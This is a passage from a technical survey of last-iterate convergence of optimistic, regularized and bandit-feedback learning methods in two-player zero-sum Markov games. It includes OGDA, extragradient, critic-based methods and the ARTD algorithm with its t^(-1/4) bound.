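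$$d_{t+1}=(1-2ia)\,d_t+ia\,d_{t-1}.$$

The solutions are combinations of $\lambda_+^t$ and $\lambda_-^t$, where $\lambda_\pm$ are the roots of $\lambda^2=(1-2ia)\lambda+ia$. For $a\le\tfrac12$ their sizes satisfy

$$|\lambda_\pm|^2=\tfrac12\big(1\pm\sqrt{1-4a^2}\big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $a=0.2523$ and the sizes are 0.965 and 0.261. The second component dies out within a few steps, and from then on the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 0.965 per step, halving in about 20 steps. Under GDA, the distance grows by 3.1% per step. For small learning rates, GDA multiplies the distance by about $1+a^2/2$ per step and OGDA by about $1-a^2/2$. OGDA converges fastest here at a learning rate of about 0.2, where the factor is close to 0.71, and it stops converging above about 0.23.

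The extragradient method takes a trial step, then moves from the original point using the gradient at the trial point. At $\eta=0.1$, this multiplies the distance by 0.970 per step. The method needs two gradients per step, compared with one for OGDA.

This argument holds only near an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Farther away, the gradients are no longer linear in the players' positions, and the calculation doesn't show whether players who start there ever get close to it.

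### A slow critic in every state

In a game with several states, OGDA can be run in every local game, but this has the same problem as with averaged policies. Payoff tables built from the current policies change as abruptly as the policies do.

Optimistic methods are especially vulnerable to changing payoffs, because they reuse a gradient from a payoff table that no longer applies. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) simulates a matrix game with changing payoffs in which OGDA diverges at a learning rate of 0.015, while extragradient converges.

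Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, slow the tables down with a critic, a separate estimate $w_t(s)$ of what each state is worth. In step $t$, both players take an optimistic step in each local game $M_s(w_{t-1})$ with a constant learning rate. The critic then moves part of the way towards the payoff they have just obtained:

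$$w_t(s)=(1-\alpha_t)\,w_{t-1}(s)+\alpha_t\;x_t(s)^\top M_s(w_{t-1})\,y_t(s),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\quad H=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $H=20$ and the critic's step size falls from 1 at the start to 0.175 after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 1,000. The method for averaged policies described above uses the same weights, but this guarantee applies to the policies themselves.

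Both players follow the same rule with the same learning rate, and neither needs to see the other's actions. If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces a Markov decision process. This is a stochastic game in which the opponent has only one action, so the same theorem shows that the learner converges to a best response.

With exact gradients and payments between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove two bounds. The first covers the average over a run:

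$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Gap}(\hat x_t,\hat y_t)=O\!\left(\frac{S}{\eta(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}}\right).$$

The second covers the last policies. If $\mathrm{dist}_s$ is the distance from $(\hat x_T,\hat y_T)$ to the nearest equilibrium strategies in state $s$, then

$$\frac1S\sum_s\mathrm{dist}_s^2=O\!\left(\frac{S^2}{\eta^4C^4(1-\gamma)^4\,T}\right).$$

The distance therefore falls like $T^{-1/2}$, and so does the duality gap, which is at most a constant times the distance. This guarantee covers both players at once, unlike the one for the two-speed method of Daskalakis and colleagues.

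### How the proof works

For a single matrix game that never changes, let $\hat z_t$ be the pair of base policies and $z_t$ the pair actually played. The squared distance from $\hat z_t$ to equilibrium then satisfies

$$\mathrm{dist}^2(\hat z_{t+1})\le\mathrm{dist}^2(\hat z_t)+\eta^2\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|^2-\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2-\|z_t-\hat z_t\|^2.$$

The positive term is the error from using the old gradient, which is wrong for a player only to the extent that the opponent has moved. The negative terms grow in size with the distance moved. The move from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$ is no longer than the moves from $z_{t-1}$ to $\hat z_t$ and from $\hat z_t$ to $z_t$ combined, so for $\eta\le1/8$ half of the negative terms from this step and the last one are enough to offset the positive term.

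The other half has size at least of order $\eta^2\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the duality gap of the matrix game. In a matrix game, this gap is at least $C$ times the distance to equilibrium, so the other half can't be small while the players are far from equilibrium. The distance therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is a linear rate.

In a stochastic game, two more terms appear on the right-hand side of the inequality for each state. One is proportional to $\eta^2$ times the squared change in the table since the last step. The other is proportional to $\eta$ times the error in the table, compared with the true local game. Wei and colleagues trace both back to the players' movements:

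1. The tables change only because the critic changes, and the critic is an average of past payoffs. The change in the tables is therefore bounded by a weighted sum of past movements of the policies, in all states.
2. The error in the tables is at most $\gamma$ times the weighted average of past errors plus the players' weighted regret in the local games. The factor $\gamma$ keeps the errors from building up.
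3. That regret is bounded by past movements plus a leftover, the squared distances to equilibrium multiplied by the critic's step size $\alpha_t$.

The negative terms cancel all the movement terms, but only after a reweighting, because a movement now has effects many steps later. They do not cancel the leftover term, which shrinks only as fast as the critic slows down. Since $\alpha_t$ falls like $1/t$, so does the squared distance in the bound, and the linear rate of the matrix game is lost. Games with a known last round avoid this problem because the last round's table never changes, so the rounds before it can settle one after another.

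### What the constants mean

The theorem requires

$$\eta\le10^{-4}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)^5}{S}}.$$

With ten states and $\gamma=0.9$, the learning rate can be at most $10^{-7}$. Up to an absolute constant, the bound on the squared distance is then $10^{34}/(C^4T)$, so it is uninformative until the players have taken more than $10^{34}$ steps.

The constant $C$ measures how steeply the gap rises as the players move away from equilibrium in the true local games. It is about 0.7 in the example game, but it can be arbitrarily small in a game just as simple. Suppose player 1 chooses between payoffs of 0.001 and 0, and player 2 has no choice. If player 1 picks the worse action half the time, its policy is 0.7 away from equilibrium, but the gap is only 0.0005. So $C$ is at most 0.0007, and $1/C^4$ is about four trillion. A player who learns slowly in this game loses almost nothing, which suggests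 that a bound on the gap need not be as pessimistic as a bound on the distance.

### Optimism with a bonus for random play

A bonus for random play removes the dependence on $C$. Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi showed this for matrix games in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021). Their players use optimistic multiplicative weights, another name for optimistic Hedge, with a bonus of weight $\tau$:

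$$\bar x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta[M\bar y_t]_a},\qquad x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta[M\bar y_{t+1}]_a}.$$

The first update is the forecast and the second is the correction. Player 2's updates have the same form. The players approach the solution of the regularized game, called the quantal response equilibrium, and their error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per step. The learning rate can be as large as about one quarter divided by the largest payoff, however small $\tau$ is, so the number of steps grows like $1/\tau$. In the example, GDA with a bonus and the same learning rate for both players needs a learning rate that shrinks with $\tau$, so its number of steps grows like $1/\tau^2$.

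Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extend the method to Shapley's games. They run these updates in every local game and add a critic. Its step size is constant, $\alpha=\eta\tau$, so it is slower than the policies but never comes to a halt. That choice restores the linear rate. For $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/(32000\,S)$, the duality gap in the regularized game is at most a constant times

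$$\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\eta\tau}{4}\Big)^t.$$

The players then have to deal with the bias. A pair of policies that solves the regularized game exactly can have a gap of up to $\tau(\log A+\log B)/(1-\gamma)$ in the original one. In the example with $\tau=0.1$, this bound is 0.28, while the true gap is 0.021. To guarantee a gap of $\varepsilon$, the players must choose $\tau$ in proportion to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and the total number of steps becomes, up to logarithms,

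$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon}.$$

So the linear rate becomes about $1/T$, which is still clearly better than Wei and colleagues' $T^{-1/2}$, and the bound no longer contains $C$. The theory still requires tiny steps. With ten states, two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it guarantees only that the error halves about every 2.5 trillion steps. In games of $H$ rounds, the learning rate can be as large as $1/(8H)$, and about $H^3/\varepsilon$ steps are enough. For averaged policies, the best bound Cen and colleagues list is $H^4/\varepsilon$, for the version of optimistic Hedge in which each player keeps its own value estimate.

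The guarantee has two limits. The critic's update includes both players' entropies, so each must tell the other how random its policy is. The players must also choose $\varepsilon$ before they start, and they then converge to a point slightly off the equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that such a guarantee is weak in a matrix game, because players who know that round $T$ is the last could run any no-regret method for $T-1$ rounds and then play their average strategies. If the bonus shrinks over time, the bound holds at every round, but the known rate for matrix games drops to $T^{-1/4}$.

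Zhang still cited the work of Cen and co-authors in October 2026 for last-iterate guarantees with full information about the game.

### A linear rate to the true equilibrium

In *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, Song, Lee and Yang (2023) combine two methods with opposite strengths to reach the unregularized equilibrium at a linear rate.

The slow method is OGDA with averaged value estimates. One player keeps a lower bound on the value and the other keeps an upper bound. The average policies approach equilibrium from any starting point at a rate of $(\log T)/T$. The rate can't be faster because the averages still contain errors from earlier steps.

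The fast method is optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) without averaging, in which each player uses the values of the current policies. Once the players are close to equilibrium, these values are more accurate than any average, and the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. The method has no convergence guarantee when the players start farther away.

The players would like to run the slow method until they are close enough to equilibrium for the fast method to work, but they don't know how close that is. So they alternate between the two. In cycle $k$ they run the slow method for $2^k$ steps, move to its average policies, and run the fast method from there for $4^k$ steps. In early cycles the fast phases may move them away from equilibrium, but after enough cycles the slow phase always ends close enough. A slow phase can still increase their distance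 from equilibrium by at most a constant factor per step, but by the tenth cycle it lasts 1,024 steps and the fast phase lasts about a million, so the fast phase's progress outweighs the loss.

The resulting bound on the squared distance is a constant times

$$(1-c\,\eta^2)^{\,t-t_0},$$

where $c$ depends on the game in much the same way as $C^2$ does above. The start-up time $t_0$ doesn't depend on the accuracy, but it is enormous. With ten states, two actions per player and $\gamma=0.9$, it is more than $10^{25}$ steps at the largest learning rates the theorem allows. The theorem is therefore best read as an answer to a question of principle: a linear rate doesn't require a permanent bonus, and both players can use the same rule without seeing each other's policies.

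| Method | Value estimates | What the current policies approach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | Critic that slows down over time | True equilibrium | Distance falls like $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Cen and colleagues (2022) | Critic with a constant small step | Regularized solution | Linear; about $1/\varepsilon$ steps for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game |
| Song and colleagues (2023) | Averaged and current values in turn | True equilibrium | Linear after a long start-up |
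| Song and colleagues (2023), fast method alone | Values of the current policies | True equilibrium, from nearby starts only | Linear |

### Optimistic methods that remember too much

Wei and colleagues chose OGDA, although optimistic multiplicative weights is more common in games with finitely many actions. The choice turned out to matter. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) had proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in matrix games with a unique equilibrium, but gave no rate. Later work found a linear rate under the same assumption, but the constant depends on the game and can be arbitrarily bad.

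Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that a better analysis cannot remove that constant. For any number of rounds, there is a small matrix game in which the gap of the players' last policies is still large. The averages of the same policies approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$.

The cause is the method's long memory. Multiplicative weights sets each action's probability according to its total payoff so far. Suppose action A has fallen 200 points behind action B, and $\eta=0.1$. Player 1 then picks A with probability $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. If A now becomes better than B by 0.1 per round, player 1 needs 2,000 rounds to get back to picking A half the time. With projected gradient steps, the probability of A stops falling at zero, however large the deficit. It starts rising as soon as A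 becomes better, and at the same learning rate it reaches one half after 50 rounds.

OGDA avoids the problem for this reason. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that the last iterates of extragradient and OGDA both converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, with no constant that can blow up in this way. This rate matches a known lower bound for the two methods. The entropy bonus also fixes the problem, because the exponent $1-\eta\tau$ makes old payoffs fade. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, a payoff loses half its weight in about 700 rounds.

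The negative result carries over to stochastic games, because a matrix game is a stochastic game that stops after one round. So optimistic multiplicative weights without a bonus has no fast last-iterate rate that holds for all of Shapley's games. Weaker guarantees are still possible. According to *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025), in games with two actions per player and a fully mixed equilibrium, the best pair of policies seen so far has a gap of order $1/T$ during an initial phase, but the players can't easily tell which pair that is.

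### Playing the average

Since averages converge fast and last iterates may not, the players could simply play their averages. This seems to break the learning method, which needs to know how its own latest strategy would have fared against the opponent's latest strategy. The 2025 paper by Cai, Luo and colleagues shows that in a matrix game nothing is lost. Let $\bar u_t$ be the payoffs of player 1's actions against the opponent's average strategy in round $t$. Payoffs are linear, so the payoffs against the opponent's hidden latest strategy are

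$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-(t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}.$$

In the one-round matching game, suppose player 2's method first gives A a probability of 0.6 and then 0.2. Player 2 plays A with probability 0.6 and then with the average probability, 0.4. Player 1 sees that A would earn 0.6 and then 0.4, and computes $2\times0.4-0.6=0.2$. This is what A would earn against the method's second strategy, which player 2 never played.

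Both players can run any no-regret method privately and play only its running averages. If they use optimistic multiplicative weights, the gap of the policies they play after $T$ rounds is at most $(\log A+\log B)/(\eta T)$ for $\eta\le1/2$. With two actions per player and $\eta=1/2$, the gap is below 0.03 after 100 rounds. The bound holds in every round, needs no bonus and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. To guard against an opponent who doesn't follow the scheme, a player can monitor its own regret and switch to a standard method if the regret grows faster than the theorem allows.

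The trick depends on linear payoffs, which Shapley's games don't have. In the example game, suppose player 2's private method produces $q=0$ and then $q=1$, so player 2 plays 0 and then 1/2. If player 1 always picks A, its totals are 0 and 0.667. For the total against $q=1$, the formula gives $2\times0.667-0=1.333$, but the true value is 2. Using the trick separately in each local game doesn't help, because the tables change between rounds. Cai, Luo and colleagues list Markov games as a direction for future work.

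### Optimistic steps without a critic

In 2020, Daskalakis and colleagues asked about a simpler procedure than those that use a critic, which is a separate estimate of the values. Both players treat the total payoff $V(x,y)$ as one function of their policies and take extragradient or optimistic steps on it, with the same constant learning rate. The fast method of Song and colleagues is nearly the same, but it uses the current policies' payoffs in each state without weighting them by how often play visits that state. Neither method needs a critic or requires the players to agree on who learns faster.

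The obstacle is the failure of the Minty condition, which can occur arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Song and colleagues get around it near the equilibrium with a reweighted version of the condition. At an equilibrium $(x^\star,y^\star)$, by definition,

$$V(x,y^\star)\le V(x^\star,y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

Splitting the difference at $V(x,y)$ gives one term for each player. Each term is that player's part of the Minty product, multiplied by a positive weight that depends on how often play visits each state. In the example the reweighted condition is

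$$-\frac{1}{1-p^\star q/2}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial p}\,(p-p^\star)+\frac{1}{1-p\,p^\star/2}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial q}\,(q-p^\star)=0.$$

At $p=1$ and $q=0.9$, where the unweighted sum is negative, the two weighted terms are −1.95 and 1.95, which sum to zero. The weights make the condition hold everywhere, but they change whenever the policies do, so each step shrinks a differently weighted distance. Close to equilibrium, the steps are short and the weights hardly change, so the gain from each step is larger than the loss from the changing weights. Far from equilibrium, nobody has bounded that loss in general.

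In the example game, a global proof is possible. The function $\psi(p)+\psi(q)$ from the analysis of GDA is smallest at equilibrium, and every GDA step with equal learning rates raises it. If $g_p$ and $g_q$ are the two derivatives of $V$, the rise away from the edges is, to leading order,

$$\tfrac12\eta^2\big[h'(p)\,g_p^2+h'(q)\,g_q^2\big].$$

An extragradient step lowers the function by the same amount, again to leading order, and projection at the edges only lowers it further. With a small enough constant learning rate, extragradient therefore converges from every starting point, even though the Minty condition fails. The argument works because the sign of each player's gradient depends only on the opponent's probability, which is generally not true in games with more states or actions.

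### Weaker versions of the Minty condition

Another route is to ask for less than the Minty condition. In 2021 Jelena Diakonikolas, Constantinos Daskalakis and Michael Jordan studied problems in which the players' direction of movement may point away from $z^\star$, but only a little where the gradient is small:

$$F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)\ge-\nu\,\|F(z)\|^2\qquad\text{for every }z.$$

Extragradient can tolerate this if its second step is shorter than its trial step. Let the trial step have learning rate $\eta\le1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast $F$ changes, and the second step $\beta\eta$ with $\beta<1$. Without constraints, the same algebra as for the ordinary method gives

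$$\|z_{t+1}-z^\star\|^2\le\|z_t-z^\star\|^2-\beta\eta\,\big[(1-\beta)\eta-2\nu\big]\,\|F(\tilde z)\|^2.$$

The distance shrinks as long as $\nu<(1-\beta)\eta/2$. With a full trial step and a very short second step, the method can handle any $\nu$ below $1/(2L)$. In 2022, Thomas Pethick and co-authors extended the approach to problems with constraints. Policies need this extension because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

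The theorem doesn't apply to the running example. The smallest $\nu$ that works is 0.062, with the worst violation at $p=0$ and $q=1$. The gradient changes fastest at $p=q=1$, where $L$ is 22, so the limit $1/(2L)$ is only 0.023. If the game continues after A, A with probability 0.3 instead of 1/2, $\nu$ falls to 0.037, the limit rises to 0.072 and the condition holds. Unlike the original condition, the weaker one covers games that usually stop soon, but it doesn't cover the long games in which the future matters most.

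Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether extragradient with a constant learning rate converges in all ratio games. They reported that it also seemed to converge in randomly generated games with several states. In 2023, Song and colleagues still listed the global convergence of OGDA without a critic as an open problem.

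## Can players converge when each sees only its own payoffs?

Players who see only their own payoffs can converge if play keeps returning to every state whatever they do. Under that condition, a method that Zhang published in October 2026 shrinks the duality gap of the players' current policies at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ over $t$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent can't be improved for this kind of guarantee, because the same limit applies to matrix games.

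### Three new difficulties

The optimistic methods with convergence guarantees assume that each player knows what each of its actions would earn. In uncoupled learning with bandit feedback, a player has to estimate this from its own payoffs.

A player that sees only its own payoffs usually estimates the payoff of each action by importance weighting. It divides the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, and enters zero for every other action. As with REINFORCE, the estimate is right on average but very noisy for rare actions, since its average square is proportional to one over the action's probability. Learners can't avoid rare actions as they approach an equilibrium, because many equilibria give some actions zero probability.

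The opponent also keeps changing. In the example game, picking A gives player 1 an expected payoff of $q(1+w/2)$, where $q$ is player 2's probability of A and $w$ is the value of continuing the game. If A has done badly lately, player 1 may have been unlucky, player 2 may have lowered $q$, or player 1's estimate of $w$ may be too high. Averaging over more rounds reduces the effect of luck, but it also mixes payoffs from player 2's old and new policies.

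Finally, players visit some states far more often than others. If one state comes up every other round and another once in a thousand rounds, the value estimates elsewhere may change hundreds of times between two visits to the rare state. The player then returns to a different local game from the one it was learning.

### The uniform hitting-time assumption

Most of the results below assume that play can't stay away from any state for long. Under this uniform hitting-time assumption, there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of policies and every two states $s$ and $s'$, play that starts in $s$ reaches $s'$ within $L$ rounds on average. If play in any state has at least a 10% chance of moving to each other state in the next round, whatever the players do, the assumption holds with $L = 10$.

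The bound must hold for every policy, good or bad, so the assumption excludes any game in which the players can avoid a state forever. It excludes a corridor in which only one action leads forward, because a player who never takes that action never reaches the far end. It also excludes games with an end state that play never leaves. The example game violates the assumption in both ways, because play never reaches the end state if both players always pick A, and never leaves it once there.

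Random restarts can repair such a game. Suppose that in every round of the example game, play has a 20% chance of jumping to one of the two states, each equally likely, and the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The future without a restart then keeps its weight of $0.625\times0.8=0.5$. What follows a restart doesn't depend on what the players just did, so it adds a constant to every total and leaves the equilibrium policies unchanged. Each state now has at least a 10% chance of leading to the other, and $L=10$. However, somebody has to build the restarts into the game, because the players can't arrange them themselves.

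*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption and proves path convergence for arbitrary games. In each round, the duality gap is measured in the true local game of the players' current state, and the average of these gaps falls like $t^{-1/10}$. Each player also adjusts its value estimates to make rarely visited states look attractive, which encourages exploration. Path convergence implies that both players earn the value of the game in the long run. It does not guarantee a good policy in states that play seldom reaches, where a player could still be easy to exploit.

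### Four bounds for the current policies

Wei and colleagues' optimistic method converges with exact gradients and can also run on estimated ones. In the estimated version, the players hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, with a small share of uniformly random actions. Each player then averages its payoffs for every state and action and takes one optimistic step. An estimate with error $\varepsilon$ needs a batch of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. Averaging out the noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples of each action, and the batch must be longer by another factor of $1/\varepsilon$ because the players try some actions only in the random rounds, whose share is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Bringing the policies within 0.1 of equilibrium takes on the order of 100 steps of a million rounds each. The players must start their batches together, and they need to know a bound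 on $L$ to choose the batch length.

Cai and colleagues removed the batches. Their players update after every round and use an entropy bonus that shrinks over time. An earlier method with such a bonus required each player to tell the other how random its policy was, but theirs doesn't. Their method converges slowly, at a rate of $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$, where $\nu$ can be any positive number. A smaller $\nu$ gives a slightly better exponent but a far larger constant, since the bound contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$. With $L=100$, this factor is a million for $\nu=1$ and $10^{24}$ for $\nu=0.1$.

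A third approach replaces gradient steps with best responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse one such method in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. Zhang compares all three with the new method, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD). The last column converts each rate into rounds, ignoring all constants.

| Method | Which policies | Kind of guarantee | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
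|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | Those after the last batch | High probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | $10^8$ |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Those after the last outer step | On average over runs | $t^{-1/8}$ | $10^8$ |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Those in every round | High probability | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | More than $10^9$ |
| Zhang (2026) | Those in every round | High probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^4$ |

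The guarantees differ in strength as well as speed. In the first two rows, the players choose their parameters for a fixed total number of rounds, and the bound covers only the policies at the end. In the last two rows, with high probability, a single run satisfies the bound in every round. Chen and colleagues bound an average over runs, so a few runs can go badly. Their bound also applies to one fixed distribution of starting states, while the others hold from every state. Their result also requires an extra condition that excludes games in which play moves between groups of states in a fixed cycle.

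Zhang converted Wei and colleagues' bound on the distance to equilibrium into a bound on the gap. That bound contains the constant that can be enormous even in simple games, so the result in the first row in particular looks better than it is.

### How Zhang's algorithm works

Cai and colleagues' method uses a single estimate of each state's value both to average out the noise in the payoffs and to define the local games that the players are learning. The estimate should adapt quickly for the first purpose but hardly move for the second, so Zhang uses a separate estimate for each. The fast one, $z(s)$, tracks what the players currently earn from state $s$, and the slow one, $w(s)$, defines the local games. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to multiplying all totals by $1-\gamma$.

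The algorithm divides play into covers. A cover ends when play has left every state at least once, so each policy gets at least one update before the local games change. During a cover, $w$ and the weight $\tau$ of a bonus for random play stay fixed. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Both players act in state $s_t$, see the payment $r_t$ and the next state, and compute the target $Y_t=(1-\gamma)r_t+\gamma\,w(s_{t+1})$.
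2. Each player updates its policy in state $s_t$, using the difference between the target and $w(s_t)$.
3. Both players move the fast estimate towards the target: $z(s_t)\leftarrow(1-\kappa)\,z(s_t)+\kappa\,Y_t$.

At the end of the cover, the players move $w$ a small step towards $z$ and lower $\tau$. Player 2's payoff is $-r_t$, so it can work out $r_t$. Both players see the same states and start from the same values, so their copies of $z$, $w$ and $\tau$ stay equal without communication.

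**The policy update.** Player 1 turns the difference into a loss $\ell_t=-(Y_t-w(s_t))/q$, and player 2 uses the opposite sign. The divisor $q$ is large enough to keep $\ell_t$ between −1 and 1. The update then works on the reciprocals of the probabilities. If $p$ is the old probability of an action and $p^+$ the new one,

$$\frac1{p^+}=\lambda+\frac{c}{1+\alpha\theta}\cdot\frac1p,\qquad\theta=\frac{\tau}{q},$$

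where $c=1+\alpha\ell_t$ for the action the player took and $c=1$ for all others. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A small floor keeps every probability above zero. The factor $1+\alpha\theta$ comes from the bonus and raises the probabilities of rare actions.

This is a gradient step in the local game, with distances measured by the log-barrier $-\sum_i\log p_i$ instead of entropy. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) had used the same regularizer for matrix games. The log-barrier prevents one lucky round from drastically changing a policy. Suppose a player with two actions gives A a probability of 0.01, picks it and gets $\ell_t=-0.5$, a good result. The importance-weighted estimate is −50. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no bonus,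 an entropy-based update multiplies the weight of A by $e^5\approx148$ and raises its probability to 0.60. The log-barrier update multiplies $1/p$ by 0.95 and raises the probability to 0.0105. However rare the action, a single payoff multiplies $1/p$ by a factor between about $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$.

**The value update.** At the end of a cover, the algorithm clips the difference $z(s)-w(s)$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, then moves $w(s)$ by $\beta$ times the result. If $w(s)=0.5$, $z(s)=0.8$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the estimate rises by 0.001 instead of 0.003. Clipping therefore keeps the local games from changing by more than the policies can follow, even when the estimates are far off. These estimates still improve, because each moves by $\beta\tau$ towards its target, while the target moves by at most $\gamma\beta\tau$.

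**The bonus.** The weight $\tau$ shrinks after every cover according to

$$\tau^+=\tau\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2\big(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{A+B}\big)}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\max\{\tau,\|z-w\|_\infty\}}\right).$$

In the example just given, if no other state has a larger difference, the last fraction is 1/3, so $\tau$ falls at a third of its full speed. The accuracy the algorithm needs therefore rises only as fast as the value estimates can improve.

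When $\tau$ is small, the averaging rate $\kappa$ is proportional to $\tau^2$, the policy step $\alpha$ to $\tau^3$ and the value step $\beta$ to $\tau^4$, so $z$ can track the changing policies and the policies can track the changing local games. These proportions also explain the exponent 1/4, because each cover lowers $\tau$ by a fraction of about $\tau^4$, and reaching a given $\tau$ therefore takes about $\tau^{-4}$ covers. A cover lasts on the order of $L$ rounds, up to logarithms. The proof shows that the local gaps and the Bellman residual both stay within a multiple of $\tau$. The duality gap does too, by the inequality that bounds it in terms of those two quantities.

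### The full bound

If both players run ARTD in a game with hitting time $L$ and payments between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round $t$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t)\le(A+B)\left[\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^9\,(t+1)}\right]^{1/4}\times\widetilde O(1),$$

where $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including those in $1/\delta$ and the number of states. The players don't need to know $L$, $\delta$ or how long they will play. They do need to know the discount factor and how many actions each of them has.

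The constants push the number of rounds far above $10^4$. With two actions per player, $L=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 only after about $2.6\times10^{17}$ rounds, even without the hidden factors. This is largely due to the discount factor, because the number of rounds grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-9}$, which is a billion here. The number of states $S$ enters the bound through $L$, which is at least $S-1$ because the least visited state comes up at most once in $S$ rounds on average.

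### An opponent who settles down

Zhang also proves that ARTD is rational, whatever method the opponent uses. If the opponent's policy $y_t$ converges to some policy $y_\infty$, then with probability one

$$\max_s\Big\{\max_xV^{x,y_\infty}(s)-V^{x_t,y_\infty}(s)\Big\}\to0.$$

The learner eventually does almost as well against $y_\infty$ as any policy could. In the example game with restarts, if player 2 drifts towards always picking A, player 1's policy eventually earns almost as much as always picking A would. The result gives no convergence rate and doesn't cover an opponent whose policy never settles.

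Wei and colleagues' corresponding result covers only an opponent whose policy is fixed from the start. An opponent whose policy settles only in the long run can mislead the learner at first. Zhang's proof therefore has to show separately that, against any opponent, $\tau$ reaches zero, but slowly enough for the learner to correct its early mistakes.

### Why the rate can't be better than $t^{-1/4}$

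For averages of past policies, bandit feedback allows a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in matrix games. *The Harder Path* proves that the policies in use can't converge that fast if neither player sees the other's actions. The proof uses a family of small games in which the row player pays the column player with these probabilities:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
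| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column player's only optimal strategy is to play each column with probability 1/2, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player's optimal strategy depends on $\varepsilon$, so it has to find out, for instance, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or −0.01. But when the column player plays optimally, the row player loses 1/2 on average with either row and learns nothing about $\varepsilon$. If the column player instead picks column 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, the average loss from row 1 is $\tfrac12+\delta(\tfrac13-2\varepsilon)$. This loss differs by $4\delta|\varepsilon|$ between the two candidate games, so telling them apart takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds.

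If the column player always picked column 1, then $\delta$ would be $1/2$, and for $\varepsilon=0.01$ about 40,000 rounds would be enough. But last-iterate convergence requires the column player to approach the fair coin, which leaves the row player with less of the information it needs. If the column player's error must also be as small as $\varepsilon$, then $\delta$ is about 0.01 and the row player needs about 100 million rounds. In general the number is $1/\varepsilon^4$, which gives the rate $t^{-1/4}$.

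This limit applies to the root-mean-square gap. For the average gap, the limit is $t^{-1/3}$, and *The Harder Path* reaches it with a method in which the players share a random number. If the players could see each other's actions, they could estimate each entry of the table separately, and the rate could return to $t^{-1/2}$.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues proved a rate of $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability for matrix games. The 2025 methods in *The Harder Path* reached $t^{-1/4}$, but one needed the shared random number and the other needed the number of rounds in advance. Fiegel and colleagues removed both requirements in April 2026, and their bound holds in every round with high probability.

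Their proof tracks the size of the regularized gradient, which is zero at the regularized equilibrium, rather than the distance to that moving equilibrium. In a simplified version with bounded noise, the bonus has weight $t^{-1/4}$ and the learning rate is $t^{-3/4}$. Each step shrinks the squared gradient by a fraction proportional to the product of the two, $1/t$, and adds noise proportional to the squared learning rate, $t^{-3/2}$. These balance when the squared gradient is about $t^{-1/2}$, so the gradient and the bonus weight both fall like $t^{-1/4}$. The log-barrier makes this argument work with real bandit feedback, where the raw estimates have unbounded noise.

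Shapley's games include matrix games, so Zhang's exponent is the best possible, up to logarithms, for uncoupled players with bandit feedback. The dependence on $L$, the numbers of actions and especially $1-\gamma$ could still be improved.

### Players who best-respond

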